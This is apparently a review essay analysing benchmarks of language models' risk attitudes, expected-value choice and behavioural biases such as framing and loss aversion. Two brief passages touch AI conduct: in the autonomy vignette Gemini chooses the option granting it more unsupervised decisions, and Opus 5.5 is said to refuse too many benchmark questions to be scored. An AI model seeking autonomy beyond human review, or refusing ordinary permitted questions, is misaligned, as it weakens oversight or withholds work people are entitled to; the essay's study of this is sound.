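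A more likely explanation is that reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, and that this habit matters more than mathematical knowledge. The Instruct model's developers designed it to respond quickly without long reasoning, which would explain why it chose less consistently despite its mathematical training. Tests that switch thinking on and off in the same Qwen3 models also support this explanation. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models chose by expected value when they treated it as the only relevant factor in their written reasoning.

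GPT-5.1 may be an exception. OpenAI's documentation lists the model's default reasoning effort as "none", and Ge and colleagues don't report which setting they used. If they used the default, GPT-5.1 chose almost perfectly by expected value without reasoning first, which would mean training had changed its immediate answers.

Two experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. One would turn thinking off in several reasoning models and ask them to answer with only a letter. The other would train two copies of a pretrained model on equally long chains of thought, one on mathematics and the other on subjects without calculation, such as history or law. If only the copy trained on mathematics chose by expected value, the claim about mathematical training would have much stronger support.

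### Results with other gambles

Two other 2026 studies suggest that reasoning-trained and conversational models differ beyond these three pairs. Tak and colleagues used a separate grid of 320 gambles to find that models that reasoned before answering responded more sharply to expected value. They also gave these gambles to Olmo 3 7B Think and Instruct.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports June 2026 tests that offered models coin flips for up to £12. Replies could run to 20,000 tokens, so the length limit was much less likely to cut off a model's reasoning. The table shows how often models took the gamble.

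| Model | Gamble had the higher expected value | Gamble had the lower expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% to 99.9% | 0.2% to 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

GPT-4o mini took the gamble 53.6% of the time when the gamble had the lower expected value. Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite error, usually refusing gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure amount. The models that followed expected value least closely therefore had no common attitude to risk, and correcting their errors could make a model either bolder or more cautious.

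## Checking whether expected-value choice holds in realistic decisions

A coin flip for tokens involves only odds and payoffs. People who consult a model about a pension or a medical treatment supply much more information, some of which may be a good reason to choose a safer option with a lower expected value. The benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues tests how such context affects a model's choices by starting from the 20-token coin flip and changing the stakes, who receives the payoff and the story around the choice.

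### The coin flip from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

The researchers gave the 20-token ladder to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, in up to three sizes. Across generations, the full-size models went from cautious to risk-neutral, and their certainty equivalents rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

Smaller models moved less steadily. The smallest size's certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 tokens in the first generation tested to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, before every size of GPT-5.6 came within half a token of risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 mini as risk-seeking because its certainty equivalent was 10.02, but a risk-neutral chooser could also produce that figure. Its fitted curve can cross 50% anywhere from about 9.5 to 10.5, depending on how it chooses when the sure amount is 10 and both options are equally good.

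Older models came closer to risk-neutral when the prompt asked them to reason first, and when they saw all eleven offers together. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount. This is plausible for reasoning, but a model shown the full list could look risk-neutral just by switching halfway down, because the offers run from 5 to 15 tokens and the expected value is in the middle. Offers from 5 to 25 tokens would show whether the model was calculating, because the expected value would no longer be the midpoint.

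The experiment also suggests that one newer model, GPT-5.6, follows expected value without reasoning first, at least when the calculation is as easy as halving 20. The researchers left the models' built-in reasoning off, and half of the conditions asked for only an answer. If GPT-5.6 had been cautious in those conditions, its average would very probably have been lower than the 9.49 observed, unless it took extra risks in the others.

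Most recent models also followed expected value in the coin-flip task in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, but not always consistently. In one version of the task, Kimi K2.5 took 94% of the gambles with the higher expected value and 10% of those with the lower expected value. In another version, it took 74% and 26%.

### Stakes from $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the stakes by offering models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble gave an even chance of winning half the expected value or one and a half times it. The prompt stated the expected value, so a model that departed from it had not simply failed to calculate it. The table shows approximate certainty equivalents as a share of expected value.

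| Model | Expected value of $10 | Expected value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90% | 76% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but would accept about $9.2 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, which has an expected value of $10 million. Neutrality in a small gamble therefore does not reliably predict how a model will handle a large one. An investor who wants risk-neutral decisions might find a model suitable on a small account, then lose expected returns after handing over the whole portfolio.

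Greater caution at higher stakes can be reasonable. Suppose someone owns $100,000 and values total wealth by its logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Their certainty equivalent would be almost 100% of expected value at $10, 98.9% at $10,000, 88.0% at $1 million and 86.8% at $10 million. The prompt didn't include the winner's wealth, so a model's choices might reasonably reflect an ordinary person's wealth. That assumption can't justify three of the models' 5% to 10% discount from expected value at $10.

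Mikaelson and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend. The models may have learned it from people, who also become more cautious when large sums of real money are at stake, or alignment tuning may have made them more cautious as the consequences grow. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compares only finished models.

Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of expected value at every scale. That result depends on the prompt. The researchers also tested a set of bare gambles, which had no story or recipient, with expected values from $4 to $200. For the gambles that paid either nothing or twice the expected value, the certainty equivalents were these:

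| Model | Even chance of $8 or nothing | Even chance of $400 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 80% | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69% | 32% |

Because of the size of the steps, a risk-neutral chooser that takes the sure amount when indifferent would score 95%. Llama, which had seemed unaffected by stakes, was now clearly cautious, and became more cautious as the stakes rose. In the gambles with the widest spread, Qwen3-8B took every sure amount on the ladder, so it had no measurable certainty equivalent. The prompt in the other experiment stated the expected value, which may have led these two models to use it. Rerunning that experiment without the line would test this.

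A little context can greatly change a model's attitude to risk. GLM-5.2 valued the chance of $400 at only 32% of its expected value, but it was risk-neutral when the prompt told it to play the 20-token game for itself. The switch from dollars to tokens doesn't explain the difference, because GLM-5.2's answers to the larger bare gambles were similar in both units.

Llama's written reasoning suggests one explanation for such differences. When a gamble was presented without a decision-maker, Llama wrote that the person's attitude to risk was unspecified and assumed one, sometimes cautious and sometimes neutral. Adding a decision-maker and a purpose made its choices close to risk-neutral in nearly every case. A model's choices in gambles without context may therefore reflect circumstances it has assumed as well as its own attitude to risk.

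### Choices for a human or an AI

The researchers next changed who would receive the tokens. The model played for itself, for a human or for another AI system, and in the last two cases had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Five of nine models changed their choices with the recipient. Their certainty equivalents, in tokens, were these:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
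|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The evidence is clearest for Opus, Kimi and GLM, which accepted about 8 tokens on a human's behalf. Llama's drop from 10.44 to 9.58 is almost as large, but a risk-neutral chooser could produce either figure. Llama may have changed only what it did when offered exactly 10 tokens.

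A model can choose by expected value for itself and still be cautious on a human's behalf. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued an even chance of $100 at 72% of its expected value, so Kimi's 78% and Opus's 80% are reasonable guesses about a person's preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50 for every recipient. The instruction was to estimate the recipient's preferences, so this looks more like a failure to use the information about the recipient than a strength.

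The models also became more cautious when the tokens had a use. Adding a consequence reliably changed the certainty equivalent in 20 of the 42 comparisons with usable data, and the model became more cautious in 18 of those 20. Many of these shifts were small. When each token was worth $10 to a human, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not change.

For AI recipients, the tokens bought extra processors or determined how strongly the researchers would steer the system's future behaviour towards helpfulness. Opus's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by 0.51 with processors and 1.06 with steering. The prompt included no exchange rate for either, so 20 tokens might not have been twice as useful as 10. If the first few tokens brought most of the benefit, it would be sensible to take a sure amount even without an aversion to risk itself.

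### Thirteen decisions with a story

Mikaelson and colleagues then wrote thirteen vignettes, each offering a choice between a sure outcome and an even chance of a better or worse one. Six concern human affairs. For instance, an agricultural adviser chooses between a crop that reliably yields 4 tonnes per hectare and one that yields either 7 or 1. The other seven concern an AI system's own resources, reputation or freedom to act.

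Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most vignettes. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the one about a pension fund. Opus was also the least stable of four current models on the token ladder.

"Strongly risk-averse" here means having a certainty equivalent below 80% of expected value, which is impossible in some vignettes. In one about schools, the risky option leads to average test scores of either 82 or 58, with an expected value of 70. Even the most cautious chooser would not accept a sure score below 58, so the certainty equivalent cannot fall below about 83% of expected value.

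A better method is to measure where each certainty equivalent falls between the gamble's two payoffs and compare that position with the model's result for the same gamble without a story. By this measure, nine vignettes made Opus more cautious, while only the pension fund vignette reliably changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Opus changed most in the vignette about an AI system's autonomy, where the risky rules let it make either 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review. Its certainty equivalent was about 31 decisions lower than for a bare gamble with the same numbers. In one reply, it chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble's expected 45, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that people should extend trust to it gradually. Gemini calculated the two expected values and chose the option with more autonomy.

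Calling Opus's answer risk-averse assumes that more autonomy is better. If an AI system has no reason to want more unsupervised decisions, the expected number of them isn't a payoff, and the system gives up nothing by choosing the smaller number. Opus's answer also fits Anthropic's aims for its Claude models. The company wants Claude to support human oversight, and plans to give it more autonomy as tools and research make its judgment easier to trust. But the benchmark doesn't test whether training towards these aims caused the answer, and Claude Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, treated the vignettes much like bare gambles.

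The medical vignette has a different problem. A policymaker recommends either a treatment that gives patients 8.5 more years on average or one that gives half of them 15 more years and the other half 2. The second treatment is risky for each patient, but across a large population its average is also almost certain to be 8.5 years. A policymaker who prefers the first treatment may therefore be avoiding inequality between patients rather than uncertainty about the total.

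### A pension fund over ten years

In the pension vignette, the manager of a teachers' retirement fund chooses between two investments for the next decade. One pays a fixed annual return. The other pays either 12% every year or 2% every year, with equal probability. Researchers can measure a model's caution by finding the fixed rate at which it is indifferent between the two, but the rate at which a risk-neutral manager would be indifferent depends on what the fund is trying to maximize.

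The benchmark uses 7%, the average of 12% and 2%, as the expected value. But retirees depend on how much money the fund has at the end. Over ten years, each dollar grows to 1.12¹⁰ = $3.11 in the good case and 1.02¹⁰ = $1.22 in the bad case, an average of $2.16. A fixed return of about 8.0% a year produces the same amount. If the fund instead maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth, the equivalent fixed return is √(1.12 × 1.02) − 1, or about 6.9%.

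| What the fund maximizes | Matching fixed rate |
|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 7.0% |
| Expected final wealth | 8.0% |
| Expected log of final wealth | 6.9% |

If the sure option returns a fixed 7.5%, a manager who maximizes expected annual return takes it, while a manager who maximizes expected final wealth takes the gamble. Both could say they were maximizing expected value. The benchmark would count the second manager as risk-seeking, although that manager is risk-neutral about money.

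Some models did use final wealth or a similar quantity. An initial check marked these calculations as errors because they didn't produce 7%, but Mikaelson and colleagues later counted them separately and found 82 such replies. Of these, 74 were about the pension fund and 73 came from newer models. In 53 of the 82, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value by the benchmark's definition.

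This ambiguity can't explain the clearest cases of caution. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini sometimes accepted a fixed 5.5%, which is below all three matching rates. Their explanations mentioned the harm to retirees if the fund earned only 2%.

In two published replies, Opus made opposite choices between the gamble and a fixed 5%. Both replies used a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which equals 1 − r for a power utility function. In one, Opus chose the fixed 5%, partly because it was better with a coefficient of about 5. This is correct, since the gamble's certainty equivalent is then about 3.7% a year. In the other, Opus chose the gamble on the grounds that its certainty equivalent would still be about 5.9% with a coefficient of 10.

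The 5.9% figure is wrong for this decision because it applies the utility function to a single year's growth, although one coin flip fixes the return for the whole decade. If the function is applied to wealth after ten years, a risk-aversion coefficient of 10 gives a certainty equivalent of about 2.8% a year, and the fixed 5% is better for anyone with a coefficient above about 2.8. This contradicts the claim in the reply that the gamble was better under any reasonable degree of risk aversion.

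All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study were also risk-averse when they chose investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Models may associate investment with advice to limit risk. However, that study tested mostly older models without written reasoning, so the shared topic of investment is only one possible reason for the similar results.

### Expected value in the written reasoning

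To learn why newer models follow expected value more closely, Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. They collected replies to the vignettes and to a token game played for a human's money. Two AI models from other developers then classified the reasoning in all 13,538 replies that chose the lower expected value, and in a sample of the rest. The researchers gave these judges the question and the reply, but not the name of the model that wrote it. They kept a category only if the judges agreed much more often than chance.

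Most of the older models calculated the expected value before choosing against it. Five of the seven stated it in at least 93% of the replies in which they chose against it, compared with 52% for GPT-4o and 31% for Llama 3.3. Wrong calculations accounted for at most 5% of any model's choices against expected value, except in the GLM family, where they accounted for up to 11%.

The details of the story often changed the choice. A model might calculate that the risky pension investment had the higher average return, then reject it because teachers relied on the money. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 set aside their calculations because of such details more often than their successors did.

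When models chose the option with the higher expected value, the share of replies that never engaged with the story also rose from older to newer models in all seven families. The largest rise was from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures show that in most families the older model already did the arithmetic and its successor gave the result more weight, which changes the usual account of how arithmetic replaces judgment. In the GPT family, the share of all replies that stated an expected value also rose, from 54% to 94%.

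The rise to 93% probably overstates how often GPT-5.6 ignored the story. The main tests used the default reasoning settings for current models, and OpenAI's models can reason without showing the user the full process. GPT-4o has no such separate reasoning. GPT-5.6's visible explanations were brief, and it could have considered the retirees, decided that the numbers mattered more, and written only the calculation. The judges couldn't agree on when a reply had deliberately set the story aside, so the researchers did not report that category.

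### When context should change the choice

A model that ignores the story has some advantages. Its choices are easy to predict, and a user who wants caution can ask for it. Expected value is also a good guide to many small, independent decisions, because gains and losses tend to even out. Several vignettes, such as the one about crop yields, include no consequence of a bad result beyond the lower number, so a model that becomes cautious has to assume one.

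But a rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which isn't the same as the expected amount of money or grain. Suppose the pension fund needs $1.60 in ten years for every dollar it has now to pay its pensions. A fixed 5% return turns each dollar into $1.63, so it always covers the pensions, while the gamble covers them only half the time. If the fund needs $1.90, the fixed return never covers them, and the gamble still does half the time. The better investment therefore depends on how much the fund needs, which the expected return doesn't include.

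The vignette doesn't state how much the fund needs, so neither choice is clearly irrational. Opus's replies addressed the missing amount, some by assuming that a 2% return would leave the fund short and others by pointing out that 5% probably would too. A stronger test would use two versions of the vignette with different required amounts and check whether the model's choice changed. A model that gambled in both versions would be ignoring relevant information, while choosing the fixed 5% both times would mean it was applying a general rule of caution.

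In a related test, Mikaelson and colleagues reworded scenarios where models tended to be cautious. In some, a low result triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording these scenarios moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the distance between the two payoffs. Rewording scenarios without such a consequence moved it by 15% to 24%, and in some of those, most of the change came from adding a one-sentence instruction to maximize the quantity.

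The models were therefore about as stable when they followed a clear rule against disaster as when they maximized expected value. They became unstable when the prompt left the goal open. For someone who relies on a model's advice, stating the goal and the consequences of a bad result may matter more than choosing a model with a particular attitude to risk.

### Drones, triage and portfolios

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* tests whether models that are cautious in one field are also cautious in others. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, assigned urgency levels to patients, and divided money among three assets. In each task, they also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five levels of caution and estimated how each participant's decisions depended on its own danger ratings. This separates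 participants who take a risk because they rate the danger as low from those who rate it as high and take the risk anyway.

The models ranked the same way in the triage and portfolio tasks. From the most cautious to the boldest, the order was Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. In the drone task, Grok 4 was the boldest instead of the most cautious, while the other five kept their order.

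The three tasks therefore rank the models identically only if Grok 4 is left out. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the agreement, even though the model removed was the one that didn't fit. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so if the rankings were random, all three tasks would rank a given five identically once in 14,400 times. Any of the six models could have been removed, which raises the probability to at most 1 in 2,400.

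The drone scores are harder to interpret. The researchers counted moves up or down in windy conditions as cautious corrections, and moves towards the goal as bold. But the wind pushed the drone only left or right, so moving up or down could not correct for it. Those moves could instead reflect how a model steered around walls, which might explain why Grok's drone score differed so much from its other two scores.

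None of the three tasks shows whether a model chose by expected value. In the portfolio task, all three simulated assets had the same expected logarithmic return, so a cautious investor lost little average return by avoiding the most volatile one. In the triage task, the scoring penalized underestimating a patient's urgency more than overestimating it, so caution was partly a response to the scoring rules.

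The ranking doesn't clearly hold for simple gambles either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious than GPT-5.2 in all three tasks. But in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Sonnet gambled 32% of the time and GPT-5.2 28% when a gamble and a sure option had equal expected values. With 572 trials for each model, that difference could be due to chance.

The paper also reports that the models' attitudes covered a much narrower range than people's, and attributes this to alignment tuning. The study included no models that were only pretrained, so it can't test that explanation. Part of the difference comes from the number of choosers. If attitudes follow a bell-shaped distribution, six random people will on average span about half the range that 100 people do.

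### Changes across generations and their causes

In most of the benchmark's model families, newer models moved towards expected value rather than becoming more cautious, even as developers extended their safety training. This counts against the simple claim that alignment tuning always increases caution, but tuning could still make a model more cautious while other training has a stronger opposite effect.

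Reasoning training is a plausible source of that stronger push, because Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models choose much more like expected-value maximizers than conversational models do. However, developers also change a model's size, data and tuning between generations, and rarely publish enough detail to separate these effects. Each generation also inherits methods and probably data from the last, so the fifteen OpenAI models are not independent tests.

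The change also varied between families. Stories reliably changed the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable cases and the newer models' in 43 of 141. Almost all of the 43 came from Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In the Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, the effect of the story nearly disappeared. GLM-5.2 chose the option with the lower expected value more often than its predecessor did, so a newer model isn't necessarily closer to risk-neutral.

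Mikaelson and colleagues argue that models became more stable because they increasingly calculate expected value and act on it. Stability alone isn't evidence of this, because the scenarios with a stated disaster show that it can also come from a cautious rule. The evidence they draw from models' written reasoning is more direct, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose.

Claude Opus 5 remained cautious in many vignettes while Sonnet 5 did not, and Opus 5.5 refused too many questions for the researchers to include it. Comparing training stages could help explain such differences. Giving the Olmo 3 checkpoints the pension and autonomy vignettes would show at which training stage the story stops affecting the choice. If the change came with reasoning training and alignment tuning had little effect, that would be much stronger evidence that reasoning training is the cause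 than any comparison between finished models can provide.

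## Checking which human biases remain in newer models

A model that follows expected value can still have some human biases. Recent models show little loss aversion, but framing effects have persisted even in models that can calculate expected values, and so has ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. There is too little evidence to conclude that the certainty effect or the overweighting of very small probabilities has persisted too.

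The usual test questions help to explain the difference.

| Bias | Question | Usual human choice | Expected-value chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | An even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | Turn it down | Accept (worth +$5) |
| Framing | After a gift of $1,000: gain $500, or a 50% chance of $1,000. After a gift of $2,000: lose $500, or a 50% chance of losing $1,000 | The sure gain, then the gamble | Indifferent |
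| Certainty effect | A certain $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. Then a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000 | The $3,000, then the $4,000 | The $4,000 both times |
| Probability weighting | Gain $5, or a 0.1% chance of $5,000. Lose $5, or a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 | The gamble, then the sure loss | Indifferent |
| Ambiguity aversion | $20 for drawing red from an urn with known or unknown odds. Then the same for black | The known urn both times | Indifferent |

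The option people tend to choose has the lower expected value only in the questions about loss aversion and the certainty effect. In the other three, the options have equal expected value, so a model can maximize expected value and still choose as people do.

### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models all of these questions except the one about the certainty effect. They tested a large model, a smaller version and a predecessor from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and none had reasoning training.

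Six of the sixteen questions were about preferences, or what the chooser wants, and the other ten were about beliefs, or how likely something is. One of the belief questions asks which hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys, one with 45 births a day or one with 15. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more.

Each model answered each question 100 times. The table shows how often the four large models gave the usual human answer to the preference questions. The last two questions don't involve risk. Narrow framing means driving five minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 one. Hyperbolic discounting means taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but preferring the $110 when both dates are moved back a month.

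| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Framing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow framing | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted the bet to win $110 or lose $100, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually turned it down. Bini and colleagues count acceptance as rational, but expected utility, the standard they use, allows some people to refuse. Someone who values total wealth by its logarithm should accept only if they have more than $1,100. The prompt didn't mention wealth, so a refusal could reflect an assumption that the chooser is poor.

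The large models did better on the questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly in most trials, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each answered eight, and Llama 3 70B answered five.

Newer and larger models gave more correct answers about beliefs but fewer rational answers about preferences. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
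|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large model against its predecessor | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large model against smaller version | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

The preference results come from only six questions, so one unusual question could change them considerably. The size comparison is also doubtful for OpenAI, because the "smaller" model is GPT-4o, which came out a year after GPT-4 and scored higher on a test of general knowledge. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

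### Famous problems and memorized answers

Most of these questions are famous, so a model's training data may include them many times, along with their explanations. A correct answer about the two hospitals is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

Memorization could also make a model look biased. Textbooks give the correct answer to the hospital question, but for the choice between $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000, they report what most people chose. A model that had memorized more of this material would answer questions about beliefs more accurately and questions about preferences more like a human, which is the pattern Bini and colleagues found.

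They offer a different explanation: advanced models rely more on RLHF, which makes their preferences more human-like, while extra data and computing power improve their beliefs. They didn't test this. All twelve models had received RLHF, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports high overall rationality, especially in larger models. But its benchmark is built from established questionnaires, so the memorization objection applies here too. Changing a famous problem gives better evidence. When Huang and colleagues shortened the St. Petersburg game, many models bid more for the worse version, although their bids for the original had looked sensible.

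### Prompts that correct a bias or strengthen it

Bini and colleagues also tried adding text to their prompts. The last two rows show changes relative to the rational-investor sentence alone, and only for the questions about framing, loss aversion and probability weighting.

| Added text | Questions | Change in rational answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Think of yourself as a rational investor who uses expected utility | Preferences | +4.3 |
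| The same sentence | Beliefs | +3.3 |
| Think of yourself as a real-world retail investor | Preferences | −3.9 |
| Rational investor, plus a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility | Three on prospect theory | −9.9 (not significant) |
| Rational investor, plus a summary of the 1979 prospect theory paper and advice to avoid its mistakes | Three on prospect theory | −28.7 |

Only the short rational-investor sentence helped, and the improvement was small. The summary of human mistakes made things much worse, raising human-like answers by about 20 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that the summary gave the models too much information. Another possibility is that models copy choices described in the prompt, even when those choices are labeled as mistakes.

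Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy loss aversion from text. If a model gives losses extra weight when it compares payoffs, its loss aversion should stay about the same when the prompt changes only in what it says other people did. If the model copies the bias from text, its choices should follow the text, even when the text gives no useful information.

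The first two experiments used invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, so a model could not have learned a preference between them in training. The stated exchange rate was one to one. The prompt included a report that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a fixed amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. At the stated rate, the lottery was always worth 10 units of either currency.

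When the fixed amount was also 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the popular currency but not in the other one. When it was only 5, 17% still did, so some gave up half the value to get the popular currency.

This isn't necessarily irrational, because people might have had a good reason for their preference. In the second experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would do the same, so this gave the models no reason to favour Tenits. They still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always inferred in its explanations that people liked Tenits better.

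### Loss aversion that follows the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih next described to the models a fictitious experiment with coin flips that paid $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version most participants were loss-averse, and in the other most were gain-seeking, weighing gains more heavily than losses. The models then faced the same coin flips. The table shows their average loss-aversion coefficients.

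| Participants in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 people, loss-averse | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 people, loss-averse | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people, gain-seeking | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people, gain-seeking | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The size of the experiment made almost no difference, although 43 people are much weaker evidence about human preferences than 10,583.

Because the losses rose in whole dollars, an expected-value chooser would score 1.10 if it rejected the flip between winning and losing $6, and 0.93 if it accepted. The gain-seeking description therefore didn't clearly make either model more willing to gamble than an expected-value chooser. If Qwen had simply repeated the majority's choice on every coin flip, it would have scored 1.75 for the loss-averse participants and 0.93 for the gain-seeking ones, which is almost exactly what it did score.

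Real research papers had a similar effect. GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a review that put human loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read one that put it at 1.07. Qwen's coefficients differed in the same direction but by less, at 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead of the abstracts, its coefficients were 1.52 and 1.08.

This last experiment is weaker evidence of copying because its instructions told the models to answer using only the text provided. A model could have interpreted that as a request to choose like the people in the paper. The currency experiments are better evidence because they asked for the model's own preferences.

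With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a minor bias, but a model that maximized expected value and rejected the even bet would score about the same. The experiments therefore show that a prompt can make GPT-4o loss averse, but not that it was loss averse beforehand.

They also found that having GPT-4o answer all the coin flips together partly fixed the problem. The described participants then affected its choice only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying them did not lower its expected winnings.

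### Loss aversion in recent models

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* offers newer evidence that is less open to the memorization objection, because it used gambles with randomly drawn amounts. Across nine tuned models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with an average of 1.96 in a recent analysis of human studies. The 1.59 came from a model whose choices the formula fitted poorly. GPT-5 nano's estimates were between 1.005 and 1.04, and Kimi K2.5's were between 1.07 and 1.28.

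Eight of the same nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses when asked how a single win or loss would feel on a scale from −50 to +50. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large wins about +50 and large losses about −26. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles, so these ratings would have been a poor guide to their decisions.

A pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, also rated gains as more intense than losses, so assistant training can't be the only cause. The paper suggests that models may learn this asymmetry from human language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones.

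Loss aversion may be less stable when models can't calculate. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fitted prospect theory to seven models after turning off reasoning or forbidding expected-value calculations. The loss-aversion coefficient was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.00 for GPT-5 mini and 0.01 for two smaller models. The extreme values are probably limits of the fitting procedure. Because the study used different models and gambles, the contrast with GPT-5 nano only hints that calculation keeps loss aversion low.

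### Framing in newly written scenarios

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested framing with new scenarios about business, careers, sport and international conflict. Five models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, chose between a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk with equal expected values. Payne scored these choices 0, 1 and 2, and subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive result means the model took more risk in the loss version, as people usually do.

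The sports scenario produced by far the largest effects, from +1.40 to +1.84. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and the models chose a guaranteed half-point advantage 89% of the time. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points, and the models chose a 25% chance of stopping the opponent from adding two more points 86% of the time.

These versions describe different situations rather than rewording the same one. In a tied game, a half-point lead is enough to win, so a coach who wants the title should take the guarantee. None of the options would let a team that is 15 points behind catch up. The models may have been trying to win instead of maximizing expected points.

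The other scenarios gave mixed results. All five models took fewer risks in the loss version of the career scenario, and the business scenario had little effect. In two military scenarios, all five took more risks in the loss version. Written reasoning made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 in these military scenarios, where its effects were +0.44 and +0.64 without thinking and +0.40 and +0.56 with it. The options had equal expected values, so calculating them couldn't settle the choice.

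Payne then rewrote the problems in mathematical symbols, and GPT-4o and o3 were indifferent every time. Payne concludes that framing effects come from the language of the scenarios. But o3's published working assumes a linear value function, which makes a chooser risk-neutral, so indifference was the only correct answer.

Framing still influences many models, though not always in the human direction. The question about gifts of $1,000 and $2,000 is a cleaner test of framing because the final amounts are identical. Three of the four large models that Bini and colleagues tested always showed the human pattern on it. Chandramouli and Gernand also found framing effects in all six of their models, but Kraishan's management scenarios mostly produced the opposite effect.

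### The certainty effect and random choice

Random choice can imitate the certainty effect, which makes the effect harder to measure. Suppose a chooser follows expected utility theory with some randomness, and takes the certain $3,000 over the 80% chance of $4,000 in 80% of trials. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Under the logistic choice rule, the chooser then takes the $3,000 option only 59% of the time. The bias score is 0.21, although the chooser gives certainty no extra weight.

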